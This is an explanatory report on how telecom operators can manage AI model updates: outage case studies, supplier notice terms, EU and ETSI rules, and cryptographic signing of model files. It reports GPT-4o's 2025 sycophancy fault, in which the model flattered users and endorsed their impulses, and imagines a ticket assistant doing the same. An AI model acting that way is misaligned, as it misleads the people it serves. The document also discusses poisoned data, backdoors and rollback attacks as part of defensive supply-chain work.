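Telstra, an Australian operator, suffered a loop of this kind in July 2026, although it involved clocks rather than models. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), a review that Telstra commissioned, describes how staff replaced the chassis of a time server in Melbourne. When the server came back at 2:50 am, its GPS card gave a date in 2006. The time from other clocks should have overridden that date, but a redesign in 2020 had allowed time servers to take the time from any available source, including servers that had taken it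 from them. The wrong date circulated until most sources gave it, and much of the network's equipment therefore accepted it. At the peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, according to *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*.

The same false majority could mislead an operator checking a retrained model. Three applications may all report that a cell performs badly only because they were trained on the steering model's records.

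The date error was also a known flaw with a published fix. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* reports that Telstra had identified a notice from 2022 and a reminder from its support supplier in January 2026. Requiring suppliers to notify operators achieves little if nobody at the operator acts on the notice.

### An average that improves while 100 cells get worse

Any of these faults may affect only some cells, so the damage may not show in a network-wide average. Suppose an operator has 10,000 cells, each carrying 10,000 calls a day, and 0.50% of calls drop. An update lowers the rate to 0.48% in 9,900 cells and raises it to 2.0% in the other 100. The network-wide rate still falls, to about 0.495%.

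| Cells | Rate before | Rate after | Dropped calls a day before | Dropped calls a day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 0.50% | 0.48% | 495,000 | 475,200 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 2.0% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| All 10,000 | 0.50% | about 0.495% | 500,000 | 495,200 |

The network drops 4,800 fewer calls a day, and a report to management would show a small improvement, but customers in 100 cells lose four times as many calls as before. The drop rate in those cells could rise to 2.48% before the network average returned to its old level. If the 100 cells were rural and carried less traffic than the others, they would affect an average over all calls even less.

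The update saves more calls than it loses, but the benefit to any one customer in the 9,900 cells is too small to notice. The harm is concentrated in a few places, one of which may contain a hospital. The operator can judge whether the overall gain justifies this harm only if it measures groups of cells separately.

Optus, another Australian operator, had a real failure on 18 September 2025 that was not visible in a national total. The cause was a firewall upgrade, again not a model update. According to an account of Kerry Schott's independent review in the trade newsletter CommsDay, republished by TelSoc, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution, but the instructions to the contractor, Nokia, did not make clear that traffic should be diverted first. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include the diversion.

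Ordinary calls soon went through other gateways, but calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, needed a new registration each time and often failed to connect by another route. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 455 did not connect. Schott linked two deaths to the outage, according to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations 1,005 times.

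Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. Telstra, which runs the emergency call service, could not see them either. Only 66 of the 605 calls got through on another company's network, and Telstra said that this increase, spread over 14 hours and three states and territories, was "not discernible" (iTnews, *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*).

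The averages do not fully excuse Optus for missing the outage. Two days afterwards, its chief executive said that monitoring had shown nothing abnormal, as iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reported. But Schott found that alerts had begun within minutes. Nokia attributed the first alert to the planned work, and during the checks after the change, staff missed a rise in call failures. Five customers correctly reported that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre escalated none of their reports.

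The most useful detail for model updates may be that Nokia rated the change as having "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. An operator can let a retrained model skip review in the same way by filing it as a routine software release. Optus has since begun testing emergency call routing before and after network changes and monitoring calls state by state, according to Critical Comms' *Optus update*.

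### When a hosted model gets worse

The Optus and Telstra failures both began with conventional maintenance. An operator that wants detailed accounts of AI updates that went wrong has to look at the companies that host general-purpose language models.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its ChatGPT assistant. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

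OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. One of these changes trained the model using users' thumbs-up ratings of earlier answers as a reward.

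OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A telecom ticket assistant with the same fault might agree with a customer that the modem is broken and order a new one when the problem is in cell A. The customer could well give the assistant an excellent rating before finding that the new modem doesn't help.

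In August and September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models without any change to the weights. They still count as model updates, because they came from changes to the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains each one:

- Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, until a routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised the share. It peaked at 16% two days later.
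- Misconfigured servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- Engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the processor, and the system sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

The small percentage of requests misrouted also understates how many users the routing fault affected. About 30% of the people using Anthropic's coding tool had at least one message misrouted, and once a user's request went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. The misrouting rate peaked at 0.18% through Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004% through Google's. Two operators using the same named model could therefore have had quite different experiences, and a test through one service would have revealed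 little about the other.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports conflicted because many people saw no problem. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's public status notice *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes.

### Defect or attack?

When calls start to fail after an update, control room staff cannot tell from the symptoms whether anyone intended the harm. A reversed sign in the steering weights does the same damage whether it came from an attacker or a careless programmer, and a valid signature on the update does not rule out either.

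Accidental faults can also look deliberate. The Optus fault blocked emergency calls but not ordinary ones, a pattern a saboteur might choose. Anthropic's compiler fault depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. An engineer looking for a backdoor might mistake that for a trigger. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In Riggio's scenario, staff attributed a malicious rApp's effects to seasonal growth.

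Customers can be without service for hours while an operator rules out an attack. An earlier Optus outage began at 4:05 am in November 2023, and Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* reports that the company was "confident" only at 10:20 am that the cause was not a cyberattack. Even an accident may help attackers later. SC Media UK quotes Hans de Vries of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, who called the CrowdStrike crash "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because a single mechanism had started it.

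An operator can begin work without settling the question, and should first find out what changed, including changes to inputs, thresholds and neighbouring applications. At Telstra, support staff could not find a record of that night's work or the right people to call, and the two main engineers on the job were by then on mandatory rest. Telstra isolated the faulty server at 7:11 am, more than four hours after the server began sending out the wrong date.

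While that search goes on, the operator should pause other updates and any automatic retraining, so that the fault doesn't spread and the model isn't trained on data the fault has affected. It should copy the model file, settings, logs and some recent inputs and outputs before going back to an earlier version, which may overwrite them. With a hosted model, it can save only the inputs it sent, the outputs it received and the times of each. If customers' emergency calls are already failing, the operator should restore service before making complete copies.

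The operator then stops the model from acting on the network, or returns to an earlier version, and checks that essential services work. A few test calls are not enough. Telstra's test calls to Triple Zero succeeded on the morning of the outage, but during the outage 611 emergency calls met an error and 59,321 connected, a failure rate of about 1%. If the failures were spread evenly, ten test calls would all succeed about 90% of the time.

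Responding to an attack differs from responding to a defect mainly in how far the operator can trust the supplier. Rolling back to an earlier version usually fixes a defect introduced by the latest release, but if an attacker has been inside the supplier's build system for months, the earlier version may be compromised too. The supplier can try to reproduce the fault by rebuilding the model from clean code and its original training data. If the fault reappears, a defect is more likely, though poisoned training data would also reproduce it. Until the operator knows more, it should phone the supplier on a number it already had, in case an intruder is reading the support tickets.

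## What suppliers must tell operators about a change

An operator investigating a bad update has to find out what changed, and it can save hours if the supplier was required to announce the change in advance. The operator has the most power to demand this notice before it signs the purchase contract. The contract matters because the relevant laws mostly cover vulnerabilities and incidents, and a retrained model that steers traffic differently may be neither.

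### Changes the contract should name

Suppliers may offer notice of "material" changes only, which lets them decide whether a change matters before anyone has seen its effects. OpenAI misjudged the effects of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it. An operator is safer listing the kinds of change that require notice, whatever effect the supplier expects.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
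| Weights | The supplier retrains the steering model |
| Training data | The supplier adds a year of records from a new city customer |
| Input processing | Free capacity arrives as a percentage instead of a fraction |
| Thresholds | A fraud tool blocks calls at 0.85 instead of 0.90 |
| Prompts | New standing instructions tell a ticket assistant to close duplicate reports |
| Runtime | The model moves to a different processor or compiler |
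| Subcontractors | The supplier switches to another company's language model |

Suppliers should list training data in its own entry, even though new data usually means new weights. If someone discovers months later that a public dataset was poisoned, the operator can then look up which of its models were trained on it.

Such a long list could overwhelm the operator with notices. Telstra had two warnings about its clock flaw and still had the outage. The supplier could instead log every change in a feed that the operator's systems can read, and send a full notice only when a change alters the model's outputs on an agreed set of test inputs. The log is still necessary because the test set will miss rare conditions. For a model that keeps learning from live data, the contract can limit how far its outputs may shift and require a notice whenever the supplier changes those limits.

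### A model notice for the steering example

A useful notice lets an engineer decide what to test and how to undo the change. The notice below is an invented example for the two-weight steering model. It includes a file hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A real notice would show the full hash.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Steering model 2.3, replacing 2.2 |
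| File hash | SHA-256, 7c1e…a904 |
| Reason | Version 2.2 sends some rural phones to distant cells with weak signals |
| Change | Signal weight rises from 0.40 to 0.55; free-capacity weight falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Inputs, thresholds, runtime and subcontractors stay the same |
| Training data | Adds six months of records from 120 rural cells |
| Expected effect | Phones stay on nearby cells more often |
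| Test results (dropped calls) | Rural: 0.90% before, 0.60% after. City: 0.40% before, 0.41% after. Stadiums and stations: 0.70% before, 0.95% after |
| Known regression | Phones may stay on a nearly full cell if its signal is strong |
| Rollback | Reload model 2.2, which works with the same xApp release |
| Security fixes | None; these ship separately |
| Dates | Notice and test copy: 1 March. Earliest activation: 31 March. Support for 2.2 ends: 30 September |

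The operator can check these statements by hand. In the farming example, the old model scored the nearby cell 0.52 and the distant one 0.63. The new weights give 0.565 and 0.51, so the phone stays on the nearby cell. For a nearly full cell with a strong signal (signal 0.9, free capacity 0.1) and a half-empty alternative (0.5 for both), the old model gave scores of 0.42 and 0.50 and chose the alternative. The new model gives 0.54 and 0.50, so it chooses the nearly full cell.

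A release note that read "improved rural steering" would also have been accurate, but it would have given the operator no reason to test the stadiums. When the supplier discloses the known regression in writing, the operator can replay a match day on the test copy, or keep version 2.2 in the stadium cells if the product can run both versions.

For a hosted model, the notice should give the exact version name, the time of the switch and an address where the operator can send test requests to the new version beforehand. A hash is of little use to the operator in this case.

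### Routine, major and emergency updates

The right amount of notice depends on the change. The periods below are illustrations for a negotiation, and no standard sets them.

| Kind | Example | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Retraining with the same inputs and no known regression | 14 days |
| Major | New inputs, a new underlying model or a known regression | 30 to 90 days, with a test copy |
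| Emergency | A fix for a flaw that attackers are using or a fault that is dropping calls | On release or earlier, with a full notice within three days |

Operators have good reasons to want long notice. Two weeks of testing covers only two weekends and may not include a major event or public holiday. Operators may also need other suppliers to help check that a new steering model works with their applications.

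But the known flaw stays in the network during the notice period. If version 2.2 drops 300 rural calls a day that version 2.3 would connect, it will drop 27,000 of them during a 90-day wait and 4,200 during a 14-day wait. If the flaw affects security, attackers may also use a detailed early notice to find it before customers have the fix. Long notice periods are also expensive for suppliers, who have to support several versions at once.

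Suppliers can avoid much of this conflict by releasing security fixes separately from retrained models. A security fix to the xApp's software can then go out within days while the retrained model gets its full month of testing. This doesn't work when the flaw is in the model's weights, because the fix is then a new model that also needs testing. In that case the operator can switch the model off or return to an older one, provided the older one lacks the flaw.

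Suppliers also have an incentive to call an update an emergency to avoid the wait. The contract should reserve that label for updates that fix flaws under attack or faults already harming service, and require the supplier to justify each use afterwards.

### What providers of hosted models promise

Customers of the large language-model companies can usually request a particular version by name, which is called pinning. The provider eventually retires that version. The table compares OpenAI's terms in November 2026, the terms in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* in December 2026, and the terms in May 2026 of Microsoft, which sells several companies' models through its cloud.

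| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews |
| At retirement | Requests fail | Requests fail | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer has opted out; otherwise requests fail |
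| Qualifications | Shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons | Some cloud platforms set their own dates | Shorter notice for security or compliance problems |

These promises concern retirement, and the stated minimum is a poor guide to how much notice a customer will get. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice although neither looks like a specialised model, and its page does not explain the difference. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, so customers can plan more than 60 days ahead.

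Notice and retirement dates depend on the platform as well as the model. Anthropic emails customers who use the Claude API directly, but tells customers on cloud platforms not to rely on an email. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on its Bedrock service. Staff who use a consumer app are under different terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, but keep them available to software customers.

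Microsoft's automatic upgrades are the greatest risk for an operator that wants to test a model before using it. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which had not been available for that deployment type until then. Microsoft generally offers a replacement model about 90 days earlier in another deployment type, Global Standard, so customers may be able to test the model but not the deployment they will end up using.

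Customers can choose to upgrade when a new default appears, upgrade only at retirement, or never upgrade, in which case the service stops. In separate guidance, Microsoft recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk uses. Microsoft also uses "Deprecated" for two different stages, which matters to operators that monitor these dates by script. In its documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers, but in its programming interface the word means the model is no longer available.

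Version names can mislead in similar ways. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different version later. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias, but "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a fixed version. In May 2026, Google Cloud's automatically updated alias for Gemini 2.5 Pro was identical to the name of the version it pointed to. A customer who pinned a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether a retirement notice also covered the undated name. OpenAI's current list includes both.

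Even correctly pinning a model's name does not fix everything that affects its answers. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights stay the same, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word can change. Anthropic calls the resulting differences minor and occasional, though the faults of August and September 2025 came from this software around the weights and were not minor for the people affected. Microsoft states that its runtime patches for generally available models "don't affect outputs", but customers can check this only by testing.

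Suppliers can also remove request settings. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. An operator that used a low temperature to sort tickets more consistently would need another method after moving to that interface.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software components in a delivery, whereas a notice describes a change. The SBOM gives each component's version and supplier and shows which components depend on which others. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the operator can search its SBOMs for every affected application.

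The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires a vendor-signed SBOM with every O-RAN software delivery, and the SBOM must meet the minimum set by the NTIA, a US government agency. The NTIA's 2021 minimum has seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the SBOM's author and the time of creation. None of them describes training data or a model's behaviour. If a supplier retrains the steering model without changing any software, the new SBOM may differ from the old one only in its date and the xApp's version number.

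An AI bill of materials fills part of this gap by also listing models and datasets. For the steering model, it would name version 2.3, its hash, the 120-cell dataset and any older model the supplier started from. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used SBOM formats, have fields for this information. The O-RAN rule does not require it, so the operator has to ask for it. The alliance acknowledges that its specifications still need work on supply-chain protection and on the data operators need for their inventories.

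Both kinds of bill are only as complete as the supplier makes them. A supplier that doesn't know its subcontractor used a poisoned dataset will still sign a list that looks accurate.

### The ETSI requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European Standard EN 304 223, is more specific about models. It uses "Developer" for whoever creates or adapts a model and "System Operator" for whoever deploys it, here the telecom operator. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

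| Provision | What it covers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-1 | Both parties follow secure software supply-chain processes | Shall |
| 5.2.3-2 and 2.1 | An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model justifies this in writing; the risk assessment and extra controls apply to both parties | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both parties re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
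| 5.2.3-4 | The operator tells end-users before it updates a model | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | The developer keeps an audit trail of design and maintenance plans, and makes it available to operators | Shall keep, should make available |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | The documents cover training-data sources, limitations and failure modes | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | The developer releases hashes of the model components it supplies | Shall |
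| 5.2.4-2 | The developer records where public training data came from and how it used them | Shall |
| 5.2.4-3 | The developer logs changes to prompts and configuration | Should |
| 5.2.5-3 | The developer shares test findings with operators | Should |
| 5.4.1-1 | The developer provides security updates where possible and notifies operators of them | Shall |
| 5.4.1-2 | The developer treats a major update as a new version and tests it again | Should |
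| 5.4.1-3 | The developer helps operators evaluate changes, for example with preview access and versioned interfaces | Should |

Most of what suppliers must tell operators concerns security. Suppliers have to announce security updates, but measures that would reveal a change in behaviour, such as sharing test results and giving preview access, are only recommended.

Because of this gap, an operator may be unable to comply with provision 5.2.3-4. End-users include employees, so an operator that follows the standard must tell its engineers before the steering model is updated. It can't do that for a hosted model unless the supplier tells it first. An operator can raise this in negotiations, and it can make every "should" in the table binding by writing it into the contract.

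ETSI first issued these requirements in April 2025 as technical specification TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles under the same clause numbers. TS 104 223 listed US guidance on SBOMs as a normative reference, meaning a document necessary for applying the specification. EN 304 223 lists the same guidance only as informative, so a contract that cites the newer standard alone should require an SBOM separately. Suppliers do not have to comply with either document unless a contract or a law requires it.

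### What the law requires

None of the laws below gives operators a general right to hear in advance that a model will behave differently.

| Law | Who informs whom | Trigger and deadline | Notice of changed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system informs its users and the authorities | Planned changes: in the instructions for use. Serious incidents: usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Partly, from December 2027 |
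| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer informs the authorities and affected users | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident: authorities get a warning in 24 hours, details in 72 and a final report later | No |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operator informs the authorities | Significant incident: warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month after that | No |
| UK telecoms security rules | Supplier informs operator, under contract; operator informs Ofcom, the regulator | Security risks and compromises: 48 hours for suppliers in the 2022 code | No |
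| US federal rules | Operator informs federal agencies | Large outages and cyber incidents | No |

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines limit critical infrastructure to essential services provided by entities that governments have designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. An operator should therefore first check whether its government has designated it.

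It must then decide whether the model is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

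In its draft examples, the European Commission treats network optimisation, load prediction and trouble-ticket management as having no direct safety function. Most models an operator buys would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway".

A steering model that acts without a person is harder to classify. The Commission says a system warning of power-grid outages is not high-risk, partly because it does not act on its own and a false warning causes no outage. A steering xApp does act on its own, and a bad one could cut off someone calling an ambulance. The supplier can reply that network optimisation is on the Commission's list. The stronger argument for a high-risk classification is the amended text, under which the consequences of failure matter, but the draft examples do not settle the question.

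The National Law Review reports that most of the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. Article 13 will require the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider planned at its first assessment. A new assessment is required for a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or any change to the purpose for which the provider assessed it. These rules come closest to a duty to announce changed behaviour, but a provider could retrain a model within its original plan without sending a separate notice.

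Updates can also bring older systems under the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under Article 111(2) for systems already on the market, which a system loses if its design changes significantly after the new rules apply.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The provider will often be the equipment vendor, in which case the operator gets no rights from this article. An operator can become the provider itself, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by putting an ordinary one to a high-risk use. The original provider must then share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use, so operators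 should check for that exclusion before they buy.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a ticket assistant, to keep documentation up to date for companies that build systems on those models, though it sets no period of advance notice.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software such as an xApp. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. A supplier must file its final report on an exploited vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and its final report on a severe incident within one month of the 72-hour report. Severe incidents include those that can introduce malicious code into a customer's systems, so a break-in at a supplier's build system would probably count, but a defective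 retrained model with no security flaw would not.

From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM and, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from new functions. This will give operators a legal argument against releases that combine a security fix with a retrained model.

Article 21 of NIS2 requires operators to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers and to consider each supplier's vulnerabilities and development practices. Change-notice clauses are a sensible way to meet this duty, but the directive does not require them. Each EU country puts NIS2 into its own law, so the details vary.

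The United Kingdom's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 require operators to use their contracts to make suppliers identify, disclose and reduce the risks of security compromises. Under the code of practice issued that year, suppliers should also report security incidents within 48 hours and deliver critical security patches separately from new features.

Under Regulation 12, if an operator wants more than 14 days to install a security patch, someone at an appropriate level of management must make that decision and record it in writing. When a patch also contains a retrained model, the operator must either keep testing short or justify the delay in writing, which is another reason to insist that suppliers release security patches and retrained models separately.

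In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires operators to report outages above certain sizes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write rules requiring substantial cyber incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Both reporting requirements concern events that have already happened.

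An older FCC rule requires the maker of a software-defined radio to get approval before it installs software that takes the radio's frequency range, modulation or maximum power outside the approved limits. However, the maker informs the FCC rather than the operator, and the rule does not cover a steering model that sends phones to the wrong cell, because the model changes none of those properties.

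### Contract terms for testing and audit

The law leaves changed behaviour largely to the contract, so the operator should secure both notice of a change and the means to act on it. It needs a test copy or preview address, and the right to refuse an update for a fixed period. The supplier should keep fixing security flaws in the old version during that period, because otherwise an operator that refuses a bad update may be left running a vulnerable model.

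Audit rights are useful if the operator can exercise them cheaply. Each year, the operator could pick one past version at random and give the supplier two working days to produce its build log, list of training datasets and test results. A supplier that can't find these records for an audit is unlikely to find them during an outage. If the training data are confidential, an independent auditor can inspect them and report to the operator.

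The same terms have to bind subcontractors, because a supplier can't pass on notices it never receives. If a vendor builds a ticket assistant on another company's language model, the vendor's contract should require it to forward retirement notices within a day or two. If the vendor takes six weeks to forward a 60-day notice, the operator has only 18 days left to test.

Large providers of hosted models may not change their terms for one telecom operator. The operator can still avoid depending on a single version by keeping a second tested model ready, or enough staff to sort urgent tickets by hand for a few days. Someone who uploads a free model to a public repository has usually made no commitments to the operators who use it. In that case, the operator can keep its own copy of the model and record why it accepted the missing documentation, as ETSI's provision 5.2.3-2 requires.

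## Checking that an update is authentic and unaltered

When version 2.3 of the steering model arrives, the operator needs to know whether it came from the supplier and whether anyone has changed it since. If the operator has the right key and checks every file, it can use cryptography to determine both with near certainty, but not whether the model is any good.

Suppose the update consists of four files. The file names and hashes here are invented, and a real SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long.

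| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | The signal and free-capacity weights | 7c1e…a904 |
| inputs.json | The order and units of the inputs | 19d0…5be2 |
| limits.json | The highest load at which a cell may accept more phones | e46a…0c71 |
| release.json | Version number, date and training data | 83f5…d21b |

### Getting the supplier's key

The supplier signs the update with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The operator needs the public key before the update arrives. If it takes the key from the same download as the model, an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the key and signature, and the check will still pass.

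A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party, and a root certificate is one that the operator trusts directly and uses to check others. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), which republishes the O-RAN ALLIANCE's text, requires the SMO to have the root certificate before a package arrives. It also requires the certificate to be sent separately from the package, over a trusted channel. For example, the supplier could hand over the certificate when the two companies sign their contract, and the operator could confirm its hash by phone.

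### Hashing the files and comparing them with the manifest

The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so reversing the sign of even one steering weight in weights.safetensors would change the file's hash.

A hash does not protect a file if the attacker can also change the published hash. The supplier therefore lists all four files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it. The operator recalculates the hashes from the files it received and compares them with the list. It should also reject any file not on the list, because an attacker who cannot alter the listed weights might add a second weights file, or a script, that the loading software uses.

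*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the whole manifest once instead of signing each file separately. Suppose a later version, 2.4, measures free capacity as a percentage and makes its weight 100 times smaller to compensate. If the supplier had signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the new weights with the old inputs.json, which still supplies fractions. Both files would have valid signatures, but free capacity would count for a hundredth of what it should.

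### Verifying the signature and the certificate

The operator's software uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact manifest. It then checks that the certificate leads back to the trusted root, was valid when the supplier signed, and has not since been revoked. The operator can hash the files before or after this step, but it should not open any of them until every check has passed.

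The certificate must also name the right supplier. Other companies and attackers can have valid certificates too, so a "signature valid" result alone does not show who signed the update. CoSAI advises recipients to compare the signer's identity with a written policy before they check the files. For the steering model, the policy would name the one supplier whose signature the operator accepts.

A supplier that keeps the same signing key for years risks having it stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk by having the signer log in to an existing account and then issuing a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can remove or alter an old entry unnoticed.

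The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash covers the whole list. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. To prove that an entry is in a log of a billion, the log has to supply only about 30 other hashes, one for each round of pairing needed to reduce a billion hashes to one.

If an attacker takes over a release engineer's account and signs a fake version 2.3, the signature will verify, but it will also appear in the log under the supplier's name. If someone at the supplier is watching the log, the supplier can then warn its customers. A supplier that does not want competitors to see its release dates can run a private log, but fewer outsiders can check it.

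### Reading the provenance record

Next, the operator reads the provenance record, the supplier's signed statement of how it built the model. For version 2.3, the record might list the same dataset and earlier model that an AI bill of materials would, along with the training script that used them to produce the new weights. The operator compares this record with the supplier's change notice. If the record lists a public dataset that isn't in the notice, the operator should ask why before going further.

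Suppliers can also sign other claims, such as a rural dropped-call rate of 0.60% on a particular test set. The signature proves who made the claim but not that it is true. CoSAI suggests that a recipient who discovers a false claim should trust that supplier less in future, but this doesn't help an operator that has already installed the model.

### Refusing an old version offered as new

An attacker who knows that version 2.2 sends rural phones to distant cells could offer it again as "version 2.4", and its signature would still verify because the supplier signed those files. The operator's software should therefore read the version number from release.json, which the manifest covers, instead of relying on the download's name, and refuse any version older than the newest one it has accepted.

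Rollback needs an exception to this rule. A named person can approve a particular older version by its hash, so the operator can return to version 2.2 without accepting every old release.

An attacker may also block new updates so that a known flaw stays in the network. With no false file to detect, the operator will notice only if it compares the updates it has received with the supplier's notices.

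### Storing the approved copy and checking it again

Once the operator approves the update, it should store the files itself and add its own signature. ETSI's O-RAN procedure for applications works this way. The operator verifies the supplier's signature, signs the package, and checks both signatures when the application starts. If the machines that run models require both signatures, an authentic update that the operator has not yet approved cannot run. The operator's signing key then becomes worth stealing, so it should not be stored on the machines that run the models.

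The steering model arrives on 1 March and may sit on a disk for 30 days before it is activated. Anyone who can write to that disk then could edit the weights. CoSAI therefore recommends checking a model when it arrives and again immediately before loading it into memory. In file-based deployment, the inference host has to make the second check because it is the machine that opens the file.

Hashing a 140-gigabyte language model at one gigabyte a second takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds, so an engineer restarting a failed service may be tempted to skip the check.

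An operator cannot run these checks on a hosted model because it never receives the files. It can confirm that it has connected to the supplier's server and record the version name the server returns, but it has to trust the supplier about which weights produced the answer.

### A common signing format and who uses it

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signed manifests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format to work with any type of model file. The manifest and signature go in a separate file next to the model, so a supplier can sign the model without repackaging it.

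A supplier can use the format with its company certificates, a self-signed certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore. A bare key carries no name or expiry date, so the operator would have to track both. OpenSSF also provides a free tool that signs or verifies a model with one command. To verify a Sigstore signature, the user gives the tool the signer's expected identity.

In June 2025 the format had a place for extra details, but it was not yet supported. A supplier that wanted to protect the version number could put it in a file that the manifest covers, such as release.json in this example.

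CoSAI recommends this format and describes three levels of maturity in signing. The examples in the last column apply them to the steering model.

| Level | What signing covers | Steering model 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's contents and its creator's identity | The files came from the supplier, unaltered |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and other materials it depends on | Training started from version 2.2 |
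| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Detailed claims that software can check against a policy | The SMO refuses the model if its record lists an unapproved dataset |

The best-documented adopter is NVIDIA. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which made NGC the first major model hub to sign models at scale. An NVIDIA employee helped edit the CoSAI document, which doesn't include a figure for how many customers verify the signatures. Neither that document nor the OpenSSF article lists a telecom equipment vendor as a contributor. An operator that wants steering models signed in this format will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

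### Why a model's name is not enough

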